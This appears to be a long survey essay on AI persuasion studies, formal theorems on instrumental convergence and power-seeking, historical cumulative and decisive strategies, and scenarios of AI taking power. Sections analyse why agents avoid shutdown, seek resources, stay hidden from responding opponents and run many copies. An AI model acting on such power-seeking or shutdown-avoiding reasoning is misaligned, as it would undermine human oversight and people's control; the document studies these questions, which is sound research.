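In most trials of persuasion by AI, each participant talks to a chatbot alone, without seeing what others think, and the average effects are large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical version of the experiment, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points towards the side the model argued for.

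Knowing the individual made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers told some models what the participant thought and why, and trained others on personal details such as age and political party. These methods added 0.43 points on average, less than a twentieth of the total effect, and none added more than 1 point. Instructing a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as it could. This matters for the claim that chaos in the brain limits manipulation, because a persuader who gains little from knowing individuals loses little when their behavior can't be forecast.

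A smaller experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), gave conflicting evidence on tailoring. In short debates involving 900 people, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents only when it had basic personal information about the person it was debating. The larger trials deserve more weight on the average benefit of tailoring because they measured it far more precisely. But none of these experiments tested a system with years of information about its users.

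Volume also mattered more than insight into the listener in another comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who had chosen the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. It usually replied with about 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true.

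### Persuasion in ordinary use

These participants had agreed to discuss politics for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The study recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a random group had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others had an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

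Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by 21.

Lack of opportunity explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money, and added features to encourage such conversations, yet 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. However, people whose earlier conversations had offered many openings for the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, and their opinions moved no further. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose users.

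Even the largest of these shifts is little use for forecasting one person. Suppose we pick one person at random who received an intervention and one who did not. If the intervention did nothing, the first would score higher half of the time. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the measured effects imply the following:

| Intervention | Average shift, in standard deviations | People needed in each group to detect it | Chance that the first person scores higher |
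|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation with an AI | 0.36 | 120 | 60% |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 14,000 | 51% |
| Fewer positive posts on Facebook | 0.02 | 39,000 | 50.6% |
| Facebook's voting message | 0.008 | 260,000 | 50.2% |

For voting, the last column counts ties as half. Researchers need fewer people if they also know how each person answered before the intervention.

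A planner with enough people can therefore rely on a shift that is barely noticeable in any one of them. Velez and colleagues note that even the effect of covert persuasion could matter in a close election. But their estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, and they expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

### How long the effects last

Most online experiments measure people's opinions within minutes. When researchers contacted participants again, much of the effect had usually gone:

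| Outcome | Effect straight after the conversation | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, after talking to GPT-4o | 100% (for comparison) | 36 to 42% of it after one month |
| Political opinions, after talking to various AI models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Political opinions, after talking to human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, which could be zero |
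| Donations to charity, AI compared with professional fundraisers | 14.7 pence more out of £1 | no detectable difference after about 4.5 months |

The first row comes from the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues and the others from the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Some effects last longer. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, talking to an AI made participants readier to admit that they might be wrong, and the effect was as large after 14 days as it was at first. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024) found that a conversation reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% for at least two months. But two weeks is too short to show that a change is permanent, and among the follow-ups of political opinions, the longest found that the effect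 had shrunk the most. In the gym megastudy, only 8% of the programmes still had a measurable effect after their four weeks ended.

A temporary shift may be enough for someone who needs votes on a known day. Someone who needs lasting support would have to keep renewing the shift, and single conversations don't show whether repetition strengthens or weakens the effect. The eight-week trial found no clear weekly growth, but its messages were few and short.

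The persuasion trials also left out most of the influence people have on each other. No opponent answered the AI's arguments, and participants did not see whether others in the trial had changed their minds. In a real campaign, friends could spread a small change in opinion, as they seem to have spread the effect of Facebook's voting message, or they could argue people back to their old views. The result might also depend on who happened to speak first, as in Music Lab.

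## Formal models of why different goals call for the same means

A candidate who needs 50,000 more votes can get them from a tiny shift in average turnout, because it doesn't matter who casts them, but a defendant who needs one particular juror's vote can't rely on a shift in an average. Formal models of choice make this difference precise. Researchers also use them to test the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means.

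### Coarse goals and the agent's own actions

Let U be how much an agent values a state of the world. Its goal is coarse if

U = g(f(state)),

where f is a summary of the full state and g gives each summary a value. For the candidate, f is the number of votes, and g is 1 for a majority and 0 for anything less.

This condition is too easy to meet. It would count even the gambler who bets that ball number 7,000 will go left, because only one simple fact about that ball matters to the bet. For a coarse goal to be useful to a planner, the summary must also be closed under the agent's own actions. For every action the agent can take,

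P(f(next) | full state, action) = P(f(next) | f(state), action).

Details then add nothing to a forecast of how an action will change the summary.

Suppose there are ten switches, five of them on, and an agent gets a point for each switch that is on at the end. It knows how many are on but can't see which. It can use a machine that picks a switch at random and turns it on if it is off, and each use deducts 0.35 points. If z switches are on, the chance of gaining a point is (10 − z)/10, whichever switches they are. That chance is 40% with six on and 30% with seven on, so the best plan is to keep using the machine until seven are on. An agent that could see every switch but had only the same machine would follow the same plan.

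In the second version, the agent may flip one switch without penalty, but must choose it by number. Flipping switch 3 gains a point if it was off and loses one if it was on, so an agent that knows only the count gains nothing on average, while one that can see the switches gains a point every time. The goal is the same in both versions, but in the second the count is no longer closed under the agent's actions.

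Suppose that a chaotic mechanism keeps changing which switches are on, but not how many, and that the agent must write its instructions a day ahead. In the first version, "pay until seven are on" is still the best instruction. In the second, even a superintelligence would gain nothing on average.

### What matters at a distance

John Wentworth's explanation of convergent goals starts from the observation that details rarely matter far away. A few microns from a transistor on a computer chip, it matters only whether the transistor is on or off, not what its exact voltage is. The gravitational pull of a distant star depends on its total mass and position, not on how the hot gas inside it moves. If X is the detailed state of one part of the world, noise hides everything about X except a summary f(X) from the parts further away.

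An agent whose goal concerns something far from X therefore needs to control at most f(X), rather than all of X. Agents with quite different goals would then compete to control the same few summaries, especially those with far-reaching effects.

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to time, using the example of a strategy game such as StarCraft, in which players gather resources, put up buildings and fight. Over a long game, a player can move any unit anywhere on the map, or tear down a building and rebuild it elsewhere at some cost. The current positions of units and buildings therefore hardly limit what the player can do much later, but the player's resources do. In this account, resources are the summary through which present choices affect options in the far future.

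This holds even in chaotic systems. A tiny change in the air alters the weather around the world within weeks, but its effect arrives mixed with the effects of countless other changes, and a forecaster who is missing information about even a few of them can't use the rest. *The Telephone Theorem*, another of Wentworth's essays, makes the same point about a box of gas, in which only fixed quantities such as the total energy survive the mixing.

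The argument gives a good reason for many agents to want control of the same summaries, but it doesn't show that they could get it. The strength of the Atlantic circulation matters to all of Europe, yet small differences in sea ice determined whether it collapsed in the NASA model. The argument also assumes that the strategy game lasts long enough for positions to stop mattering. If one attack is about to decide the game, one unit's position may matter more than everything the player has saved.

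### Taking resources from a neighbour

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the argument for gathering resources. Its model universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. Some actions produce new resources. The agent values the final state of each region separately, adds up these values, and follows the plan with the highest total.

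The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns every resource it uses and at some point yields more. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in some region, and a cheap lunch there would provide the resources for a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then extracts resources from that region. The same holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

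They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 turns it into X permanently and releases one unit of energy, and one unit of energy can change a 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose its home region is 0000 and a neighbouring region, which it doesn't care about, is 1010:

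1. Using only its own region, the agent has to burn one bit for every bit it improves. It ends with two 1s.
2. If it burns all four of the neighbour's bits, it can turn its home into 1111.
3. The neighbour's bits are therefore worth two extra points. The agent would still take energy from the neighbour if it had anything less than two points at stake there.

This goal is coarse because it depends only on the number of 1s. The numbers of 0s, 1s and Xs in each region are also closed under the agent's actions, as long as the agent can tell the bits apart.

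Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that an agent indifferent to what happens on Earth would take energy from both the Earth and elsewhere, unless collecting the Earth's energy used more resources than it yielded. This helps to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave the Earth alone because the other sources are so much larger. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter holds about ten times that much. Similarly, the agent would trade with people only while trade brought in more resources than force would.

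Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the theorems but finds them unsurprising. He argues that an agent that doesn't care about people will not treat them well, just as he grinds coffee beans without worrying about their welfare. He adds that designers could simply give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had anticipated part of this objection. If the neighbours like their region as 1010, an agent that gives the region a high weight will still turn it into 1111, because the agent values 1s rather than what the neighbours want. So besides giving the region a high weight, the designers must get the content of the goal right. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard that would be, and the theorems provide no evidence about it.

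### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do not assume that goals depend on resources. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They define the *power* of a state as the best average reward an agent could earn from there onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions.

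Suppose an agent stands at a junction with three branches. At the end of a branch it must choose one final state and stay there forever. If each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best of k states has an average reward of k/(k + 1), and this is the power of a branch with k final states. Six different rewards can be assigned to the six final states in 720 ways:

| Branch | Final states | Power | Assignments that make this branch best |
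|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/2 | 120 |
| Left | 2 | 2/3 | 240 |
| Right | 3 | 3/4 | 360 |

An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward would therefore avoid shutdown under 600 of the 720 assignments.

The proof that shutdown can't win such a count doesn't need random rewards:

1. Take any assignment that makes shutdown best.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one particular final state on the right.
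3. The right-hand branch is now best.
4. Different starting assignments give different results after the swap. There are therefore at least as many assignments that favour the right as favour shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this argument, which apply whenever one set of options contains a copy of another. Shutdown is an easy case because no other state can be reached from it. Their theorem guarantees only that at least half of the assignments favour the larger set. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises this to three-quarters for a small example and shows that the share grows with the number of copies. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

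The shutdown result concerns a very patient agent. An agent that cared only about its next reward would have no reason to prefer a branch with more final states. The result is also not true by definition, because the path to a state with more power can be the worse choice for most reward functions. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second path is best for two-thirds of random reward functions because going through the higher-power state is usually a detour.

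### From possible goals to trained systems

We can't work out how likely a real system is to have a certain kind of goal just by counting the possible goals of that kind. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and they could aim for one of the 120 assignments that favour shutdown. Thorstad makes this objection, and adds that a system trained with rewards may develop internal processes far more complex than the reward itself. Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that designers try to choose good rewards and that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and they say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But they reply that it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from actual training.

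Thorstad also argues that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful for its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the rule of law. This shows why it is risky to infer behaviour from a single goal. It doesn't refute the theorems, though, because the reward function in these models includes everything the agent values, including its scruples. An agent with strong enough scruples is one of the exceptions in the count.

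His argument about the amount of power is stronger. Many people want more money, but very few try to take over the world. A theorem that most goals favour keeping some options open doesn't imply that they favour disempowering humanity.

Another difficulty is that the count depends on how finely the model describes the world. Suppose a rich agent and a poor agent each press one of two buttons ten times, which gives each of them 1,024 possible sequences. If every sequence counts as a separate final state with its own random reward, the two agents have the same power, and money gives no advantage. Suppose instead that goals depend only on outcomes, and that the poor agent can reach two outcomes and the rich agent ten. The poor agent's power is then 2/3 and the rich agent's is 10/11.

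Resources are therefore a convergent means for goals about outcomes, but not for goals drawn at random over every detail. This supports Wentworth's view that convergence has to do with summaries. It also means that "most goals" has no fixed meaning until someone decides which details count.

### How much is enough

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the usefulness of resources doesn't imply that an AI would want extreme amounts of them, because an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring none, but that is alarming only if those are the agent's only two choices. If the agent could also acquire moderate resources, many goals give it no reason to prefer extreme ones. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as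 likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

One reply is that the world is unpredictable, so extra resources are a useful reserve. Suppose a plan costs 100 units on average, with a typical error of 10 that nobody can forecast. If the costs follow a bell curve, the chance that the agent can afford the plan is:

| Resources | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 120 | 97.7% |
| 130 | 99.87% |
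| 1 million | practically 100% |

Unpredictability therefore gives the agent a strong reason to hold 130 units instead of 100, but hardly any reason to hold a million instead of 130. This fits Sharadin's argument in a companion paper that any convergent reason to acquire extreme resources is probably very weak.

However, a weak reason to get more resources can still decide what an agent does if it gives up almost nothing to get them and they would harm nothing it values. The reserve may also have to be much larger if the amount needed has a heavy-tailed distribution. With a tail exponent of 1, making a shortfall ten times less likely takes ten times the resources. For some goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, no amount of resources is enough. Sharadin's argument works well against the claim that nearly *every* goal calls for extreme resources, but less well against the worry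 that a particular AI might have a goal that does.

### Power over uncertain outcomes

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has raised a different objection, that power is trivially useful if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's ends without sacrificing anything. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow found only a few convergent tendencies when assuming little about the designers: keeping options open, preserving one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

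Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds with a model that allows for chance. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and each plan gives it a *lottery*, a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An option gives the agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. Tarsney then draws the agent's goal at random, without favouring any outcome, and proves two main results. If option A offers every lottery that option B does and some others, the agent is more likely to choose A. If A extends B's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose A.

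Survival usually fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. The case for money and energy is weaker because it assumes that they help with any goal.

Tarsney responds to the charge of triviality by arguing that the results also imply that agents will take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of achieving its goal, and extra resources would raise this to 70%. If trying to get them brings a risk p of total failure, the attempt is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 0.7 > 0.6, so the agent would accept a risk of up to about 14%.

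But the theory's predictions are limited, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. An agent choosing between a fortune and an army gives up some possibilities either way, so nobody can predict its choice without knowing its goal. Tarsney expects the theory to predict more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would offer almost everything the alternatives do.

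### Where chaos enters the models

None of the theorems about goals includes chaos:

| Model | Chance events | Details hidden from the agent | Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's argument | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a source of noise, but with no theorem about goals |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | No | No | No |
| Turner and colleagues, main theorems | Yes, with known odds | No | No |
| Tarsney | Yes, with known odds | Only as known odds | No |

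Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their agent as "more or less omniscient". In the main theorems of Turner and colleagues, the agent always knows exactly which of finitely many states it is in, so it has no small errors that could grow. Turner and colleagues caution that most real tasks are only partly observable, and that irregular randomness can break the symmetry their main theorem needs.

Tarsney's model is the easiest to extend. If an agent can't forecast the details, each of its plans leads to a spread of outcomes, and the range of lotteries available to it shrinks. More resources are still worth having whenever they improve the odds, but they may be worth much less. If, because of chaos, extra resources raised the chance of success only from 60% to 61%, the agent would accept a risk of at most 1.6% to get them, and it would accept no risk if they didn't change the odds.

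Being unable to forecast details can also change which option gives an agent more power. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they describe an agent with an astronomical number of possible actions. If it goes left, half of these actions lead to one final state and half to another. If it goes right, all but two of the actions lead to a single final state, and those two lead to a second and a third.

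With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows all this has a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that has to learn by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two special actions, so its power on the right is only 1/2 and it does better on the left. If the special actions stayed the same, more knowledge would remove the agent's disadvantage on the right. If a chaotic process changed them before every attempt, past trials would not help the agent find them, and it would have to rely on outcomes that many different actions can produce.

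## Past campaigns: many small gains or one decisive stroke

A casino can't forecast the next spin of its roulette wheel, but a small advantage on every bet makes it very likely to end the year in profit. This is a *cumulative strategy*, which succeeds by adding up many small gains, none of which is essential. A *decisive strategy* depends on one action or a short chain of actions. Chaos in the details should harm a decisive strategy more, because small errors have less chance to cancel.

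### The arithmetic of a small edge

Suppose a player wins or loses one coin on every bet, with a 51% chance of winning. After n bets, the player is ahead by 0.02n coins on average, while luck typically moves the result by √n coins. The average lead therefore grows faster than the effect of luck:

| Bets | Average lead | Typical effect of luck | Chance of being ahead (a tie counts as half) |
|---|---|---|---|
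| 1 | 0.02 coins | 1 coin | 51% |
| 100 | 2 coins | 10 coins | 58% |
| 1,000 | 20 coins | 32 coins | 74% |
| 10,000 | 200 coins | 100 coins | 98% |

The table assumes that the player can always afford the next bet. A player with few coins may lose them all before the edge has had time to matter. The *gambler's ruin* formula gives the chance of this:

1. Let r be the chance that the player's holdings ever fall one coin below their present level.
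2. If the next bet loses, which has a 49% chance, this happens at once. If it wins, the holdings must later fall by two coins, which has a chance of r². Therefore r = 0.49 + 0.51r².
3. The solutions are 1 and 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96. The smaller one applies because the bets favour the player.
4. To lose all of k coins, the holdings must fall by one coin k times, so the chance of ruin is (0.49/0.51)^k.

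A player who starts with 10 coins has a 67% chance of losing them all. With 50 coins the chance is 14%, and with 100 it is about 2%.

The size of each bet matters as much as the size of the reserve. Suppose a player with 100 coins keeps betting until they have either doubled or gone:

| Coins on each bet | Chance of doubling if each bet has a 51% chance | Chance of doubling if each bet has a 49% chance |
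|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 49% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 98% | 2% |

A player with an edge should make many small bets. A player at a disadvantage does best by staking everything at once, so a decisive strategy can make sense for someone who expects to lose a long contest.

A plan with several essential steps is usually riskier than any one of its steps. If ten steps must all succeed and each has a 90% chance, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But if the planner can try each step twice, and the attempts are independent, each step has a 99% chance and the plan has about a 90% chance. A plan with many steps is therefore risky mainly when a single failure can't be repaired.

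### The war on Japanese shipping

In 1952, the American naval officer J. C. Wylie drew a similar distinction in military strategy, between *sequential* and *cumulative* strategies (Jones, 2025). In a sequential strategy, each step depends on the one before, as when American forces advanced from island to island towards Japan in the Second World War. In a cumulative strategy, the actions don't depend on one another. Wylie's example was the American submarine campaign against Japanese merchant ships. He called each such action "no more than a single statistic" (quoted in Holmes, 2015, *Cumulative Warfare*).

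The official American tables, *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*, support this description. Japan lost 8.6 million tons of merchant shipping in the war. American submarines sank 1,113 of the ships, totaling 4.8 million tons, or 55% of the loss. The average ship they sank was about 4,300 tons, only 0.05% of Japan's total loss, so the total hardly depended on which captain found which ship.

The outcome depended on whether Japan could replace its ships as fast as it lost them. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, which the American government set up in 1944 to study the effects of air attack, found that Japan entered the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and gained another 4.1 million by building, capturing or requisitioning ships. By the end of the war, 8.9 million tons were sunk or out of action. Losses only slightly exceeded gains in 1942. Japanese shipyards then greatly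 increased their output, but losses grew faster. Imports of 16 major commodities fell from 20 million tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944, and to 2.7 million in the first half of 1945.

The Survey estimated that this loss of imports alone would have left Japan's war production 40 to 50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945, even if no bombs had fallen on Japanese cities. Many of the factories that American bombers destroyed were already running out of raw materials.

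The submarines' success does not show that planners can foresee where a cumulative campaign will lead. According to *The American Wolf Packs*, the US Navy did not anticipate this success in its pre-war games and exercises because it expected submarines to scout for its battle fleet. *The Whipsaw at Work* (Eno, 2018) quotes Wylie's admission that even afterwards he could not say precisely when the turning point came, only that it did.

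### What made Japan surrender

In *Maritime Strategy*, a 1952 lecture at the Naval War College, Wylie called "economic suffocation" the main instrument that forced Japan to give in. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947) called the war on shipping "perhaps the most decisive single factor" in the collapse of Japan's economy and military supplies, a narrower claim that does not cover the decision to surrender.

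Japan's industrial output had fallen to about 40% of its peak by July 1945, yet its government fought on. The United States then dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, the Soviet Union declared war on 8 August, and the United States dropped another atomic bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to bring about the surrender, according to The Japan Times' *Soviet checkmate finished Japan* (2005). Other historians give the bombs more weight. The Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered before November anyway, but the Nuclear Museum notes that some historians have found flaws in its work.

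American commanders had disagreed about the same question before the war ended. Eno reports that Navy leaders thought a blockade could finish the war, while Army leaders thought it would take far too long, if it worked at all. Because all the pressures acted on Japan together, the record can't show how long the blockade alone would have taken.

There is much stronger evidence that the campaign destroyed Japan's ability to fight than that it caused the surrender. Destroying that ability was a coarse goal because it depended on totals such as tonnage and imports, whereas the surrender depended on what a handful of leaders decided in a few days.

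Holmes reads Wylie as doubting that a cumulative strategy can compel an enemy on its own, partly because the loss of one more merchant ship shocks nobody. Wylie's lecture describes sea power as combining slow pressure with a few critical thrusts that would not be critical without that pressure.

The American advance in the Pacific was less fragile than a plan in which ten steps must all succeed, because American forces moved along two routes and could bypass a stronghold instead of capturing it. At Rabaul, for example, they used air attacks to neutralise a Japanese base with about 100,000 troops and never invaded it.

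Wylie's other main example, the British war against Napoleon after 1805, had even less of a fixed plan. Britain kept up economic pressure, paid allies across Europe, and landed armies wherever Napoleon was weak. When he responded in force, Britain withdrew its armies and waited for another opening. It had to recognise opportunities when they came, not forecast them years ahead. But the strategy also relied on Napoleon's disastrous invasion of Russia in 1812. Wylie credits British diplomacy in the Baltic with helping to cause the invasion, but a more cautious emperor might not have invaded.

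### Coups d'état

Coups provide a long record of decisive strategies. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempts in 94 countries. It defined a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader. An attempt succeeded if the plotters held power for at least seven days. By this standard, 227 attempts (49.7%) succeeded. The 1991 Soviet coup counts as a failure because it removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

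The proportion has hardly changed since. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* gives a later total of 491 attempts, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successes up to 2024, which is again about half. Powell and Thyne noted a rise after 2003, when 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, but if every attempt had an even chance, 12 or more out of 18 would succeed about 12% of the time.

An observer can forecast reasonably well how many of the next hundred coups will succeed, but the plotters have only their own attempt, which may depend on one decision. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia failed because he could not win enough support in the army.

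### What the famous cases hide

The attempts in the data are not a random sample of plots, because most hopeless plans are never attempted. This helps explain the high success rate of one half. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that plotters risk prison, exile or death, so they act only when they have some assurance of success.

The data also leave out plots that the authorities stopped early. In older lists of coups, Powell and Thyne found 167 cases with no open attempt to seize power, most of them plots or rumours. If all 167 were real plots that failed, counting them would lower the success rate from 50% to 36%. We don't know the right correction, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression and some real plots leave no public trace. The Cline Center, a research group at the University of Illinois, records thwarted conspiracies as a separate category.

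Coup plotters also start from inside the state. A general who seizes the capital in one night may have spent thirty years rising through the army, so even a decisive stroke can depend on influence built up slowly. The coup success rate of one half does not indicate an outsider's chances.

Selection bias can also make cumulative strategies look more effective than they are. In the Second World War, German submarines sank roughly 14 million tons of Allied merchant shipping, nearly three times as much as American submarines sank in the Pacific, and Germany still lost. *The Effects of the World War II Submarine Campaigns* compares the two campaigns and stresses that Germany faced enemies with far greater industrial strength, who could build ships faster than Germany sank them. The result of such a campaign depends on whether losses outpace replacements, so someone who studied only the American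 one might wrongly conclude that steady attrition works. There have been too few of these campaigns to calculate a success rate and compare it with the one for coups.

### How AI could gain power

Accounts of how AI might take power from people differ in a similar way. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. An AI that improved very quickly might gain such a lead before anyone could match it. With a large enough lead, many different plans would work, so the final step would not have to be a gamble like a coup.

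Critics of this account, including the economist Robin Hanson, doubt that one project would get so far ahead. They expect progress to come from many organisations that copy and trade with one another, which would keep any lead small. Past coups and wars are a limited guide, because none involved an opponent as far ahead of everyone else as Bostrom imagined.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more gradual account in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In it, institutions use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime. These goals slowly drift away from what people want, and people lose the ability to correct course. Some AI systems may also learn to seek influence and behave well as long as that gains them more. This process can still end abruptly if a crisis makes many automated systems fail at once and people can't recover control.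 One objection is that companies, voters and regulators would notice systems that served them badly and fix them along the way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or openly hostile AI. Governments and companies now need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to serve human interests. If AI replaced people in these roles, that reason would weaken, and competition could push every institution away from serving those interests.

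*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for leaving out part of the mechanism. Another common objection is that people who still controlled well-behaved AI systems could use them to protect their own position, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds. This objection is serious, but it holds only if people act while they still have enough influence to impose such a tax.

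Nobody needs a plan in this scenario, so "cumulative strategy" describes it only loosely. The scenario shows how trends in aggregates, such as the share of work that people do, could shift power without anyone forecasting the details, but it does not show that an AI could cause such a trend on purpose.

Gradual and sudden accounts can also describe two stages of the same process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. An AI could also gather resources slowly and then take one large risk. Losing access to its computers before then would be its equivalent of the gambler's ruin, which is one reason it might care about avoiding shutdown.

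### Shared setbacks and opponents who respond

Cumulative plans have two main weaknesses. One is that a common shock can affect many of the bets at once. If the results of the bets have a correlation of just 0.01, the chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them falls from 98% to about 58%, the same as if the player had made only 99 independent bets.

Until late 1943, American submarines carried torpedoes that often ran too deep or failed to explode, so the same fault reduced every crew's chance of success. The Navy survived this because it had time and a large reserve. An AI that ran thousands of copies of itself could make gains much faster than a submarine fleet, but one security update or flaw in its reasoning might stop all the copies at once.

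The other weakness is that opponents can notice the trend and respond. After 10,000 bets at 51%, the average lead is twice the typical effect of luck. That is enough for the player to be fairly confident of being ahead, and for an opponent who keeps the same count to be fairly confident that the game isn't fair. If the opponent reduces the player's chance to 49%, the lead shrinks as fast as it grew. A cumulative plan is therefore hard to keep both reliable and hidden, unless the opponent is counting the wrong thing or the gains come too quickly for anyone to react.

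In the First World War, Germany's opponents did react. Ships totalling more than 800,000 tons sank in April 1917, after Germany began its unrestricted submarine campaign, but losses fell after Britain began to group its merchant ships into protected convoys. An essay in VQR, an American magazine, argues that the campaign was doomed because Britain had found effective counters to the submarine by the time it started. Given the losses in April, that makes the outcome sound too certain.

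Japan responded much less effectively in the 1940s. The Survey attributes much of the American success to Japan's failure to expect heavy submarine attacks and to its late, badly organised convoys. By the last months of the war, convoys and detours had cut the freight that each ship moved by 43%, so the defence itself reduced Japan's supplies. By mid-1944, Japanese officials with access to the figures could see the economic disaster coming, but they could not overrule an army that was confident it could repel an invasion.

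## Arguments about chaos and superintelligence, goal by goal

The Japanese officials of 1944 could see what was coming but lacked the power to change it. The argument that chaos would limit a superintelligence is about the reverse problem, an agent that has enormous abilities but can't foresee the results of its actions.

### The case that chaos sets a ceiling

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no physical mind could calculate the whole future, however much thinking power, memory and speed it had within the laws of physics. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined such a mind in 1814, one that could predict everything because it knew every force and position in nature. A physical superintelligence would have small errors in its measurements, theories and calculations, and chaos makes small errors grow. Extra intelligence therefore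 can't improve some skills beyond a certain point.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the same two writers, compares three games. Most adults play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't do better. Chess can be played much better than humans play it, and computers have done so since 1997. In pinball, a superintelligence would have to rely on faster reactions or, like professional players, avoid the chaotic parts of the board.

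The argument works best against intricate plans. Heninger and Johnson describe a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends in human extinction. At least one link in such a chain would involve a chaotic system, and the plan would fail there. They add that they have heard such stories only in conversation, and that few people's worries depend on them.

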